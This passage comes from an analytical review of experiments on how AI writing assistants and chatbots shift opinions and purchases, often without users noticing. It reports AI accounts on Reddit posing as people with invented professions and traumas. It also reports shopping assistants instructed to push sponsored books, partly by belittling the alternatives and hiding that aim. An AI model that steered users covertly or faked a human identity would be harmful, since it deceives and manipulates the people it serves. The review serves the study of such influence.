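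In the salary experiment by Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), the suggested phrases were too short to contain much of an argument. The University of Chicago attributes their effect to the words evaluators used as they wrote, not to persuasion. That is plausible, but the evaluators were writing from memory, so someone who saw "analytical" might have taken it as a reminder of what was in Jennifer's résumé, which would be a kind of information.

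### People who accepted no suggestions

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted no suggested words. If their attitudes also moved, then accepting the model's text isn't necessary for influence. Dissonance and self-perception would then be hard to use as explanations, because both start from something the person has said or written.

Accounts of this result differ. Dolan writes that the shift occurred "even among" these participants, which means that they moved as a group. Williams-Ceci, in the same article, says that attitudes shifted "even including" them, and Science News also describes an average that includes them. That average could shift even if they didn't. If the other 70% moved by 0.7 points and the non-accepters did not move at all, the overall shift would still be 0.49, or nearly half a point.

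Suppose the non-accepters' opinions did shift. They wrote their essays while slanted suggestions appeared in front of them, and they could have borrowed an idea without pressing the tab key, as people did in *Reactive Writers*. A writer whose essay leans toward testing has at least as much reason to conclude that she favours testing when the words are all her own as when the model wrote some of them. The shift would therefore count against self-perception only if the non-accepters' essays were no more favourable to testing than the control group's.

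Biased scanning can more easily explain a shift among people who don't accept the suggestions, because it only requires them to have the arguments in mind. Greenwald's 1969 experiment is a close parallel. He asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised, then told each to expect to write an essay in favour of an arbitrarily chosen side. They judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid, and then gave their opinion again without ever writing the essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0, compared with 9.4 for those who expected to argue for general education.

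Greenwald also found that students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it, while those who expected to oppose it judged the two sides about equally. He considered "biased scanning" a poor name because preparing to argue for the other side seemed to remove a bias. Nobody told the participants in the AI experiments which side to take, so they may not have become open-minded in the same way. Greenwald also could not tell whether his students' opinions moved because they accepted the assignment, silently rehearsed the essay, or judged the arguments differently.

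Comparing people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few doesn't show whether accepting them changes opinions either. Jakesch and colleagues cite the strong influence on people who accepted suggestions often as support for the idea that behaviour changes belief. But people whose views already matched the assistant's accepted more of its text, so agreement could have caused the acceptance. Experimenters would need to randomly assign who can accept suggestions, for example by disabling the tab key for half of the participants so that they can only read them.

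### A slant from the first sentence

The structure of the 2023 posts may also help explain why opinions moved. People in the control group tended to open with two favourable statements about social media, continue with two that were more critical, and end on a critical conclusion. Posts written with either assistant also became more critical toward the end. But from the first sentence onward, posts written with one assistant were more favourable than the control group's, and posts written with the other were more critical.

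Jakesch and colleagues argue that if the assistant had persuaded people through good arguments, the difference should have grown as the arguments accumulated, as researchers had observed with human co-writers. The lack of growth is only weak evidence that the arguments didn't persuade people. The first suggestion could appear as soon as a participant paused, so the first sentence might already contain the model's words. The scores also measure the text at each point, not what the writer believed. Someone could accept a favourable opening without believing it and become convinced by the fourth sentence, and her post would be just as slanted at the start as at the end. The researchers could have asked people their opinion partway through, but that would have drawn attention to the purpose of the study.

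The pattern fits the explanations based on writing, because people had slanted text from the start that they could justify or draw conclusions from. It does not support any one of these explanations over the others.

### An experiment that could separate two explanations

Neither research team claims to have identified the mechanism. Jakesch and colleagues call for further research to find it, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team's experiments "were not designed to pinpoint a specific cognitive mechanism". Both studies measured attitudes once after the writing, by which point all five explanations predict a shift toward the assistant's side.

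Some of the explanations are hard to separate, even with an experiment designed to do so. In his 1975 paper, Greenwald examined two attempts to test dissonance against self-perception by making people's original opinions more prominent to them. Dissonance was supposed to predict more change, because the clash with the essay would be more obvious, and self-perception was supposed to predict less, because people would have a clearer sense of their own view. Greenwald showed that each theory could also predict the opposite. Dissonance theorists had themselves said that a prominent opinion may resist change. And behaviour that contradicts a known opinion can be especially revealing. For example, if a priest who has long opposed abortion joins a picket in favour of it, an observer may conclude that he now supports it strongly. Greenwald concluded that measures of what people think could not decide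 between the theories, although physiological measures might.

Biased scanning and self-perception should be easier to tell apart. Suppose half the participants write with an assistant that favours one side and half with an assistant that favours the other, and researchers then use a survey to measure the gap between the two halves' attitudes. Before the survey, a third of the participants do nothing, a third write down the best arguments they can think of on both sides, and a third see their own post again with every passage they accepted or adapted from the assistant highlighted.

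If biased scanning is responsible, listing arguments on both sides should narrow the gap, because it brings the missing arguments back to mind. Highlighting the assistant's text should not, since it shows people the same one-sided arguments again. If self-perception is responsible, highlighting should narrow the gap, because the post becomes weaker evidence of what its writer thinks. Listing arguments might narrow it too, since thinking through both sides could give people a clearer sense of their own view, so highlighting is the better test. It would not separate self-perception from dissonance, however, because people could also ease their discomfort by telling themselves that the assistant wrote that part.

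Such an experiment would have to be large. In the 2023 study, the two assistants left their users' attitudes about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Researchers would need roughly 780 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a step had halved this gap. That is about 4,700 people in total, nearly twice as many as took part in the 2026 study.

### Which explanations predict unawareness?

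Of the possible explanations, self-perception most clearly predicts that people will be unaware of the influence, because it works only if they treat the words as their own. Someone who thinks "I only wrote that because the assistant suggested it" has no reason to infer her opinion from what she wrote. The theory also fits the finding that the 2023 assistants affected people's recollections of their earlier views. A person who works out her opinion from her post could easily assume she had always held it.

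Biased scanning is likely to leave a writer unaware that she was influenced, but it can also work when she is aware. Arguments that come to mind easily may feel like her own thoughts, and nothing prompts her to look for missing ones. But she could notice that every suggestion favoured the closure and still have those arguments in mind when she answers the survey.

New information should often leave people aware that something influenced them, even if they miss the slant. If the shuttle buses changed Ana's mind, she might know that they did without noticing the slant. She can defer to the assistant only if she has some idea of which position it supports, but she may think that position is simply correct. Dissonance requires people to register, at some level, a conflict between what they wrote and what they believed, and Williams-Ceci describes them as consciously adjusting the attitude they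 report. Dissonance therefore gives less reason than self-perception to expect unawareness, but it doesn't rule it out, because Festinger and Carlsmith's theory leaves open whether people know why their opinion changed.

Jakesch and colleagues instead take participants' lack of awareness as a sign that the influence was partly subconscious. But participants who learned something from a suggestion and thought it gave a fair picture would also call the assistant balanced, as would those who deferred to it. Even if participants reported their awareness accurately, which is a separate problem, calling the suggestions balanced is compatible with all five explanations.

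## Do chatbots shift political opinions without being noticed?

A chatbot can influence opinions without writing any of the user's text. The user asks a question, reads the reply and decides what to think or choose. Self-perception and dissonance start from what a person has written or said, so they explain less of this influence, while new information and deference may explain more. A chatbot can also argue at greater length than an autocomplete tool, giving several paragraphs of points that favour one side and then answering objections.

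### A partisan chatbot, four obscure topics and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot without disclosing its political slant. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and hidden text attached to each message made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers checked that this worked by giving each version a political questionnaire. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and 0% for the liberal version.

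The researchers told participants only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks. Afterwards, they told them that the chatbot might have been biased and offered to let them withdraw, but nobody did.

In the opinion task, participants rated their support for two little-known policies on a seven-point scale, discussed each with the chatbot, and rated it again. One was a policy that conservatives typically support, either covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) or a foreign policy of acting without allies. The other was a policy that liberals typically support, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Participants had to send at least three messages and sent about five on average.

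The table shows how opinions moved in each slanted group compared with the neutral group. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift than with the neutral chatbot, and negative numbers a more liberal one.

| Participants and chatbot | Policy conservatives support | Policy liberals support |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | −0.85 | 0.01 (no clear difference) |
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | 0.98 | 1.44 |
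| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −0.79 | 0.20 (no clear difference) |
| Republicans, conservative chatbot | 0.19 (no clear difference) | 1.42 |

These numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, so each is the logarithm of an odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.98 means Democrats with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift (e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in three of the four cases where its slant opposed their party.

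Fisher and colleagues explain one of the three null results as a ceiling effect, in which Republicans already supported the conservative policies so strongly that the conservative chatbot could not raise their support much further. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

The other two null results occurred because the neutral chatbot itself moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on the policies that liberals support, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. This shift also accounts for part of the two largest coefficients in the table, which compare people who used the conservative chatbot with people whom the neutral chatbot had made more liberal.

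Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no party leaders to follow on obscure issues, so their opinions depend on which aspect of the issue is most prominent. About 81% of opening messages asked what the policy was. A plain answer about the Lacey Act will probably mention protecting wildlife, which few people oppose. A chatbot that doesn't take sides can therefore still change opinions, so a comparison with a "neutral" model does not measure the full effect of talking to a chatbot.

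The second task was closer to a decision. Participants imagined being a mayor with money left to divide between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a division to the chatbot, discussed its feedback, and then submitted a final version. The largest changes came when the chatbot opposed the participant's party:

| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
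|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These figures compare participants' final budgets with their first versions. The neutral group's budgets could change too, so the researchers also compared each slanted group with the neutral one. In that comparison, only four of the eight changes in the table were statistically significant at the 5% level: both changes to education, the Democrats' increase for veterans and the Republicans' cut to public safety. Across all combinations of party, slant and budget area, 12 of 16 comparisons were significant. The overall pattern is convincing, but some of the individual changes could be due to chance.

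Nearly half of the participants (48%) asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget. They may have been willing to follow its advice because no real money was at stake. They knew they were consulting an AI and could have noticed that its advice changed their budget. The researchers concealed only that the chatbot was partisan.

In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of participants who used a slanted chatbot later said it was "likely" or "definitely" biased. That share was much higher than for the slanted writing assistants, whose suggestions most people called balanced. It may overstate how many people noticed the actual slant, since anyone who suspects all AI systems of bias would also have given one of those answers. Participants who reported bias shifted about as much as those who did not, so some of the influence the study measured may have been on people who had noticed the slant.

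### The same techniques with different considerations

To compare the slanted chatbots with the neutral one, Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each budget conversation, and they checked a sample of the labels by hand. All three versions relied mostly on the same techniques, such as appealing to values or authority and oversimplifying consequences. The differences between versions were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

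The versions differed much more clearly in their framing, or which aspects of a decision they emphasized. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, with phrases such as "the safety of our citizens", and about what the city owed its veterans. The liberal chatbot talked more about fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents.

Suppose a mayor proposes giving each of the four areas a quarter of the money. One chatbot replies that the plan is balanced but that residents need to feel safe before they can benefit from anything else. Another also calls it balanced but says that good schools prevent many of the problems the police deal with later. Both replies are reasonable, and neither needs to contain a false statement or mention a party. The mayor could notice that the first reply emphasises safety, but to recognise a slant she would have to think of what it leaves out. The students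 in the career-plan experiment faced the same difficulty, because they could not see what the assistant would have written about a man.

The analysis shows how the slant appeared in the conversations, but not that framing changed participants' budgets. The chatbots may also have recommended specific amounts, which participants could have copied regardless of the reasons given. To test framing separately, researchers would have to keep the recommended amounts the same and vary only the reasons.

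### Slants that nobody planned, and slants that people can see

Fisher and colleagues wrote political slants into their models' instructions, whereas Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, examined the leanings that models already had. They found that 18 language models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump in a simulated vote, then had 935 registered US voters discuss the two candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The voters' choices shifted toward Biden overall, although nobody had asked the models to persuade anyone. These models are now old, and current ones may lean differently.

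Fisher and colleagues' participants were probably easier to influence because the topics were obscure. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used a familiar topic, US defence spending, with chatbots that argued for either an increase or a decrease. Moderates tended to move toward the chatbot's position, for example when it proposed spending the money on domestic priorities. People with strong views were more likely to resist, and some became more attached to their original position. Conservatives often responded to the chatbot that favoured cuts by changing the subject to immigration or distrust of government. Those who did so had probably noticed which position the chatbot favoured, even if nobody disclosed it.

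*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that always disagreed with the user, always agreed, or gave a balanced view, in a study of 83 people. Of the participants with the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one. This 28-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 53 percentage points. A chatbot that contradicts the user in every reply makes its position obvious, so any influence it has is not evidence about slant that users don't notice.

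However, even a chatbot's open disagreement can be less obvious than its designers expect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers asked participants straight after a conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they recognised agreement more reliably than disagreement, perhaps because the chatbots disagreed so respectfully. A courteous chatbot can concede several points before it objects. By contrast, people noticed the writing assistants' slant more easily when they disagreed with it.

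### Hidden source, hidden position and hidden aim

These experiments and the larger ones on AI persuasion concealed different things. Suppose Ana discusses the car-free centre with someone online. The source is hidden if she doesn't know that an AI is writing the messages. The position is hidden if she doesn't know which side the messages favour, for example because she takes them for a fair summary. The aim is hidden if she doesn't know that somebody is using the conversation to change her mind.

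Any of these can occur without the others. A campaign might use an AI to write messages that openly argue for the closure, then send them under a volunteer's name, which hides only the source. A chatbot might lean toward the closure because of its training data, so its position may be hidden even though no one is trying to persuade users. Or a chatbot might tell Ana that it likes the plan while its operator conceals an instruction to win users over. She then knows the source and the position but not the aim, and the operator is covertly steering her.

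Participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but did not know its position or that the researchers were testing whether it would sway them. Because the researchers told none of them, the experiment shows how a slanted chatbot can affect people when its slant is undisclosed, but not how much the concealment contributed. Measuring that would require giving two groups the same slanted chatbot and disclosing the slant to only one. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) comes close, because some of its 2,144 participants read about political bias in ChatGPT before it tried to persuade them.

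### Chatbots that argue openly

In most of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion, participants could see which side the AI was arguing for. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

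The chatbots still changed people's preferences. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in the US, conversations of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than a typical video advertisement does. Scientific American describes larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest shift occurred among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelics. People's minds may be harder to change about a familiar presidential candidate than about a single proposal.

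*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger study, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The consent form said that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. The paper's main text doesn't mention telling participants that the model would try to persuade them, but they could easily have worked this out once it began to argue for a statement they had just rated.

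Across the conditions, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective. Afterwards, participants wrote an explanation of any change in their ratings, which would at least have prompted many of them to consider whether they had changed their minds.

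*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is often cited as evidence about hidden AI persuasion, although it hid only whether the opponent was a person or an AI. The researchers assigned 900 Americans to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, in a ten-minute debate against either another person or GPT-4. Participants knew that their opponent held the other side, and learned only at the end whether it was human. The researchers had also told them to concentrate on being persuasive instead of trying to spot an AI, which revealed that they might be facing one.

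About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly said that their opponent was an AI, but 48% of those who debated a person also said that their opponent was an AI. The gap of about 27 percentage points indicates that participants could recognize the AI to some extent, though some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) compared with a human opponent without them. Without the details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

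The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim, because the corrected difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that personal details help only a little. No method they tested for tailoring arguments to the user added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

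*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the researchers did not ask them to guess. On UK policy issues, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

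The researchers had not told participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person, but the pace of the conversation may have revealed this. The AI replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, participants rated it as more human-like, but its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about that of coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore didn't depend on being mistaken for a person. It seems to have come from the amount of information in its messages, because the slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

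| Experiment | What researchers told participants | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | They would use AI language models to complete tasks | Position and aim |
| Lin and colleagues | An AI would try to persuade them | None of the three |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | The study might involve a conversation with an AI | Possibly the aim, though participants could infer it |
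| Salvi and colleagues | They would debate an opponent on the other side | Source, until the end |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Not whether their partner was a person or an AI | Source |

### What open persuasion says about hidden influence

The 9.4 points measure how much a chatbot can persuade people by arguing openly, so they are not evidence that chatbots shift opinions without being noticed. If Ana changes her mind after an AI tells her it will argue for the closure and gives her ten reasons, she may know exactly what happened. She might later forget where the reasons came from or underestimate how far her view moved, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

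We also can't infer the size of a hidden effect from the effects of open persuasion. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may resist more, so the same arguments might work better from a chatbot that seemed neutral. But a chatbot would struggle to seem neutral while using the methods that worked best in these experiments, such as making 37 claims for one side in a quarter of an hour. To hide its position, it would have to drop some of those claims or add some for the other side, which would probably make it less persuasive. The kind of framing that Fisher and colleagues found may be easier to hide, but nobody can calculate from the existing results how much hiding a position reduces persuasion. The experiments used different topics, models and outcome measures, so we can't simply compare their effect sizes.

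Participants in the open experiments failed to notice false information. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive instructions could make a model less accurate. A version of GPT-4o told to use plenty of information made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. People can therefore know that an AI is trying to persuade them, and which side it is on, without realising that some of their reasons for agreeing are false.

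### A hidden source on Reddit

Participants in all these experiments knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were being studied. The team ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment and analyses the comments. The 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing that an AI had written them.

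Language models generated sixteen possible replies to each post, and another model selected one, which the software published after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, other models first inferred characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation from the user's past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that person.

The team did not contact the community's moderators until 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The study's lead researcher received a formal warning. A draft of the results is no longer public.

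Users of r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, so they could see each comment's position and knew it was meant to change their minds, but they didn't know an AI had written it. This is nearly the reverse of what people knew in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Many comments also made false claims about who was writing. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% claimed a personal identity or background that no language model can have, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience. If Ana changed her mind about mental health care because a commenter claiming to be a trauma counsellor described her patients, she would be relying on evidence that didn't exist.

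Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the user in some way, while 73% also conceded or agreed with something. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. They conclude that the AI appealed to authority far more often than people on the forum usually do. But the comparison relies on earlier studies of human comments rather than human replies to the same posts, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

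They also looked for mental shortcuts in the comments. About 44% used a vivid example as evidence of how common something is, and 41% based estimates of likelihood on how well something fitted a stereotype or story. The paper's summary emphasises confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but it appeared in only 24% of comments, fifth among the eight biases. The analysis gives no comparable figures for human comments, which may contain just as many shortcuts.

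Jaidka and Ahmed used another language model for the labelling, then compared a sample of its bias labels with two people's judgements. The labels matched those judgements about 95% of the time. But the researchers had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions, and they acknowledge that it may be less accurate on other comments.

Even perfect labels of what the AI wrote would not show how it affected readers. When a comment changes a forum user's view, the user can award its author a "delta", and publicly reported totals for the AI accounts ranged from 6 to 12 each. These totals leave out readers who changed their minds without saying so, and they may include deltas awarded out of politeness. They also can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been, because that would require comparable human replies to the same posts.

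The public archive doesn't identify which model or version of the experiment produced each comment, so other researchers can't use it to test whether tailoring replies to users made a difference. It also contains no survey of the users, some of whom may have suspected that they were arguing with an AI and replied anyway. Members of the community pointed out that some of the users may themselves have been automated accounts. The experiment shows that undisclosed AI accounts can take part in political arguments for four months on a forum whose rules forbid them. It doesn't show how many people those accounts persuaded, or how many of those people would have objected more to who was making the argument than to the argument itself.

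## Can an AI assistant steer purchases and financial choices unnoticed?

Shopping experiments have an advantage over experiments on political opinions because researchers can observe what people choose instead of asking how much they agree with a statement. The motive for covert steering is also clearer in shopping, since a company that earns more from some products than from others has a reason to make its assistant favour them without telling users.

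### Two novels by the same author

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of such steering. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK chatted for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which they would buy. The researchers picked books with the same author and similar prices and ratings so that few people would start with a strong preference. The assistant ran on GPT-4, and the researchers used its system prompt to instruct it to favour one book subtly, without lying, by stressing that book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses.

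In one conversation, a participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime novels. *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, seemed the better match, but the assistant had instructions to sell *Norwegian Wood*. It admitted that a fantasy reader might prefer *Kafka on the Shore*, then suggested that trying something outside one's usual genres was exciting. When the participant agreed, the assistant praised their "adventurous spirit" and gave that as the reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*.

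About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other book, according to Werner and colleagues. As in the experiments on writing, this is a net difference between two groups whose assistants had opposite slants. The study had no neutral assistant for comparison, but if the two slants worked equally well, each shifted choices by about 18 percentage points relative to a neutral assistant.

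Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants correctly said afterwards that the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and nearly all of them named the right book. It helped that they had read in the instructions that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Perhaps surprisingly, 39% still missed the steering. But their situation differed from that of a shopper who thinks the assistant works for her, and they had little reason to be careful because nobody paid for a book or received one.

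### One sponsored book in five

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, removed the hint for most participants and made the choice real. (Salvi and Horta Ribeiro also worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment.) In two preregistered studies, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. The researchers later found they could not supply the books and paid participants the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.

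The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it showed each participant as sponsored, though no publisher had paid for this. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books suited the participant as well as the rest on average. Without any promotion, people would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page, on which sponsored books took the first two of every ten places. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books and displayed them in a row with the sponsored one first. For one group, it described every book in neutral language. For another, its instructions told it to persuade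 the participant to choose the sponsored book, and for a third they also told it to hide that it was doing so. (A fifth group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, which made no clear difference to their choices.)

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Detection score | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% | 33.1% |
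| Assistant, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Each participant's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no steering. The detection score is the average across participants.

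Putting sponsored books first did little by itself. The share of sponsored choices on the search page was close enough to 20% that the difference could be due to chance, and the neutral assistant's share was not clearly higher. The neutral and persuasive assistants used the same screen and put the sponsored book in the same place, so only their instructions differed. The persuasive assistant raised the share by another 34 points, and that increase must have come from its language, not from the position of the books or the experience of chatting. Position may matter more for products like batteries, where a buyer may take the first acceptable pack, than for novels, where a buyer will probably look at several.

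Salvi and colleagues found no clear differences between the five models. However, only about 80 people used each model in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point gap. The result suggests that more than one company's model can persuade shoppers, but it doesn't show that the five are equally persuasive.

The effect is also large enough to support the conclusion that some people were steered without noticing, which the experiments on writing could not. In the persuasion group, 22.3% of participants reported any steering. Even if all of them chose a sponsored book, another 39% of the group chose one and reported nothing. Only about 20% of the group would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, so at least 19% seem to have changed their choice because of the promotion without reporting any steering. The true figure is probably higher, because some of those who reported steering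 will have chosen an unsponsored book. The same calculation for the concealed assistant gives a minimum of only about 6%, which is small enough that it could be close to zero. Both figures assume that people reported whatever they had noticed.

### Praise for one book and faint praise for the rest

The researchers listed eleven techniques the assistants might use to persuade people and had three other AI models look for them in every conversation. They counted a technique only when all three models found it, and the results closely matched two people's judgements on a sample.

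Assistants told to persuade used superlatives or emotional language more often for sponsored books than for others, by 96 percentage points. They were also more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points) and to make claims about its reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (by 43 points). They rarely made demonstrably false claims.

Assistants attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones (by 55 points), and more often gave unsponsored books a flat description that read like a genre label (by 42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

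This second set of techniques had the strongest association with sponsored choices. When the assistant attached warnings to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one, users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade more by diminishing the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book.

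That conclusion is less secure than the main result. The models' techniques varied in response to each customer, so something about the customer may have affected both the technique and the customer's choice. The analysis also had little chance of finding an effect of praise, because nearly every conversation contained it.

If the conclusion is right, though, it helps explain why so few people noticed. A shopper can discount gushing praise for one book, but a dull sentence about another doesn't look like persuasion unless she knows the assistant could have described it enthusiastically. The mayors who discussed their budgets with a partisan chatbot had a similar problem.

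### What concealment cost

The e-book experiment estimates how much influence a shopping assistant loses by hiding its aim, which the experiments with political chatbots could not show. Telling the assistant to conceal its intent lowered the detection score from 17.9% to 9.5%, but also lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. That share was still about 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral assistant.

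The loss came mostly from the models using these techniques less. When they were told to conceal, the gap between sponsored and unsponsored books fell from 42 points to 8 for flat descriptions, from 65 points to 33 for appeals to personal taste, and from 67 words to 29 for length. After the researchers controlled for the techniques and for measures of style such as length, less than 2 of the 20 points remained unexplained. To look fair, an assistant has to describe the other books properly, which gives the customer reasons to choose them.

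Concealment may not have made steering of a given strength harder to notice. Compared with the neutral assistant, the openly persuasive one raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection by 14.3, while the concealed one raised them by 13.8 and 5.9. Both therefore added about 4 points of detection for every 10 points of persuasion. The instruction to conceal may simply have made the models persuade less, which would explain why fewer people noticed. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out some extra benefit from hiding. A better test would compare the concealed assistant with an openly persuasive one that is mild enough to sell the same number of sponsored books.

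The comparison also has a small weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two assistants. They ran the group with the openly persuasive assistant in January 2026 and the group with the concealed one in February. However, they recruited both groups in the same way, and a gap of two weeks is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points.

A seller that cares only about immediate sales would do better with the openly persuasive assistant. Concealment makes more sense for a company that expects to lose customers or attract a regulator's attention when people notice the assistant's aim.

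### The book or a dollar

Steering someone toward a book doesn't necessarily harm her, because she may enjoy it as much as the one she would otherwise have chosen. To measure how much participants valued their choice, the researchers offered each one $1 instead of the book. In a trial run, almost everyone had accepted a $2 offer.

Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues infer that the assistants created "genuine conviction", since people who had merely gone along with a sales pitch should have given up their book more readily. The result does count against the worry that many people had merely gone along. Compared with the search page, the persuasive assistant's effect on the share who kept their book was between a 5-point fall and a 14-point rise, after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

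The test can't show that the steering was harmless. Suppose Ana would on her own have found a novel worth $6 to her, but the assistant steers her to one worth $3. She would keep the book in either case, so the test would miss her $3 loss. It can detect a change only if the book's value to someone crosses $1, and for most participants that value was already below $1.

Another problem is that participants made this choice straight after the conversation, before reading any of the book. A few changed their minds when the researchers then revealed the sponsorship. If the assistant had exaggerated how much they would enjoy the book, they would have been more willing to keep it, even if it later disappointed them. We would therefore expect a high keep rate from either good advice or effective overselling. Asking participants a month later whether they had finished the book, and what they thought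 of it, would have been a better test of harm.

The design also limited the possible harm, because participants paid nothing and the sponsored books were as good on average as the rest. A real seller might promote products it can't otherwise sell.

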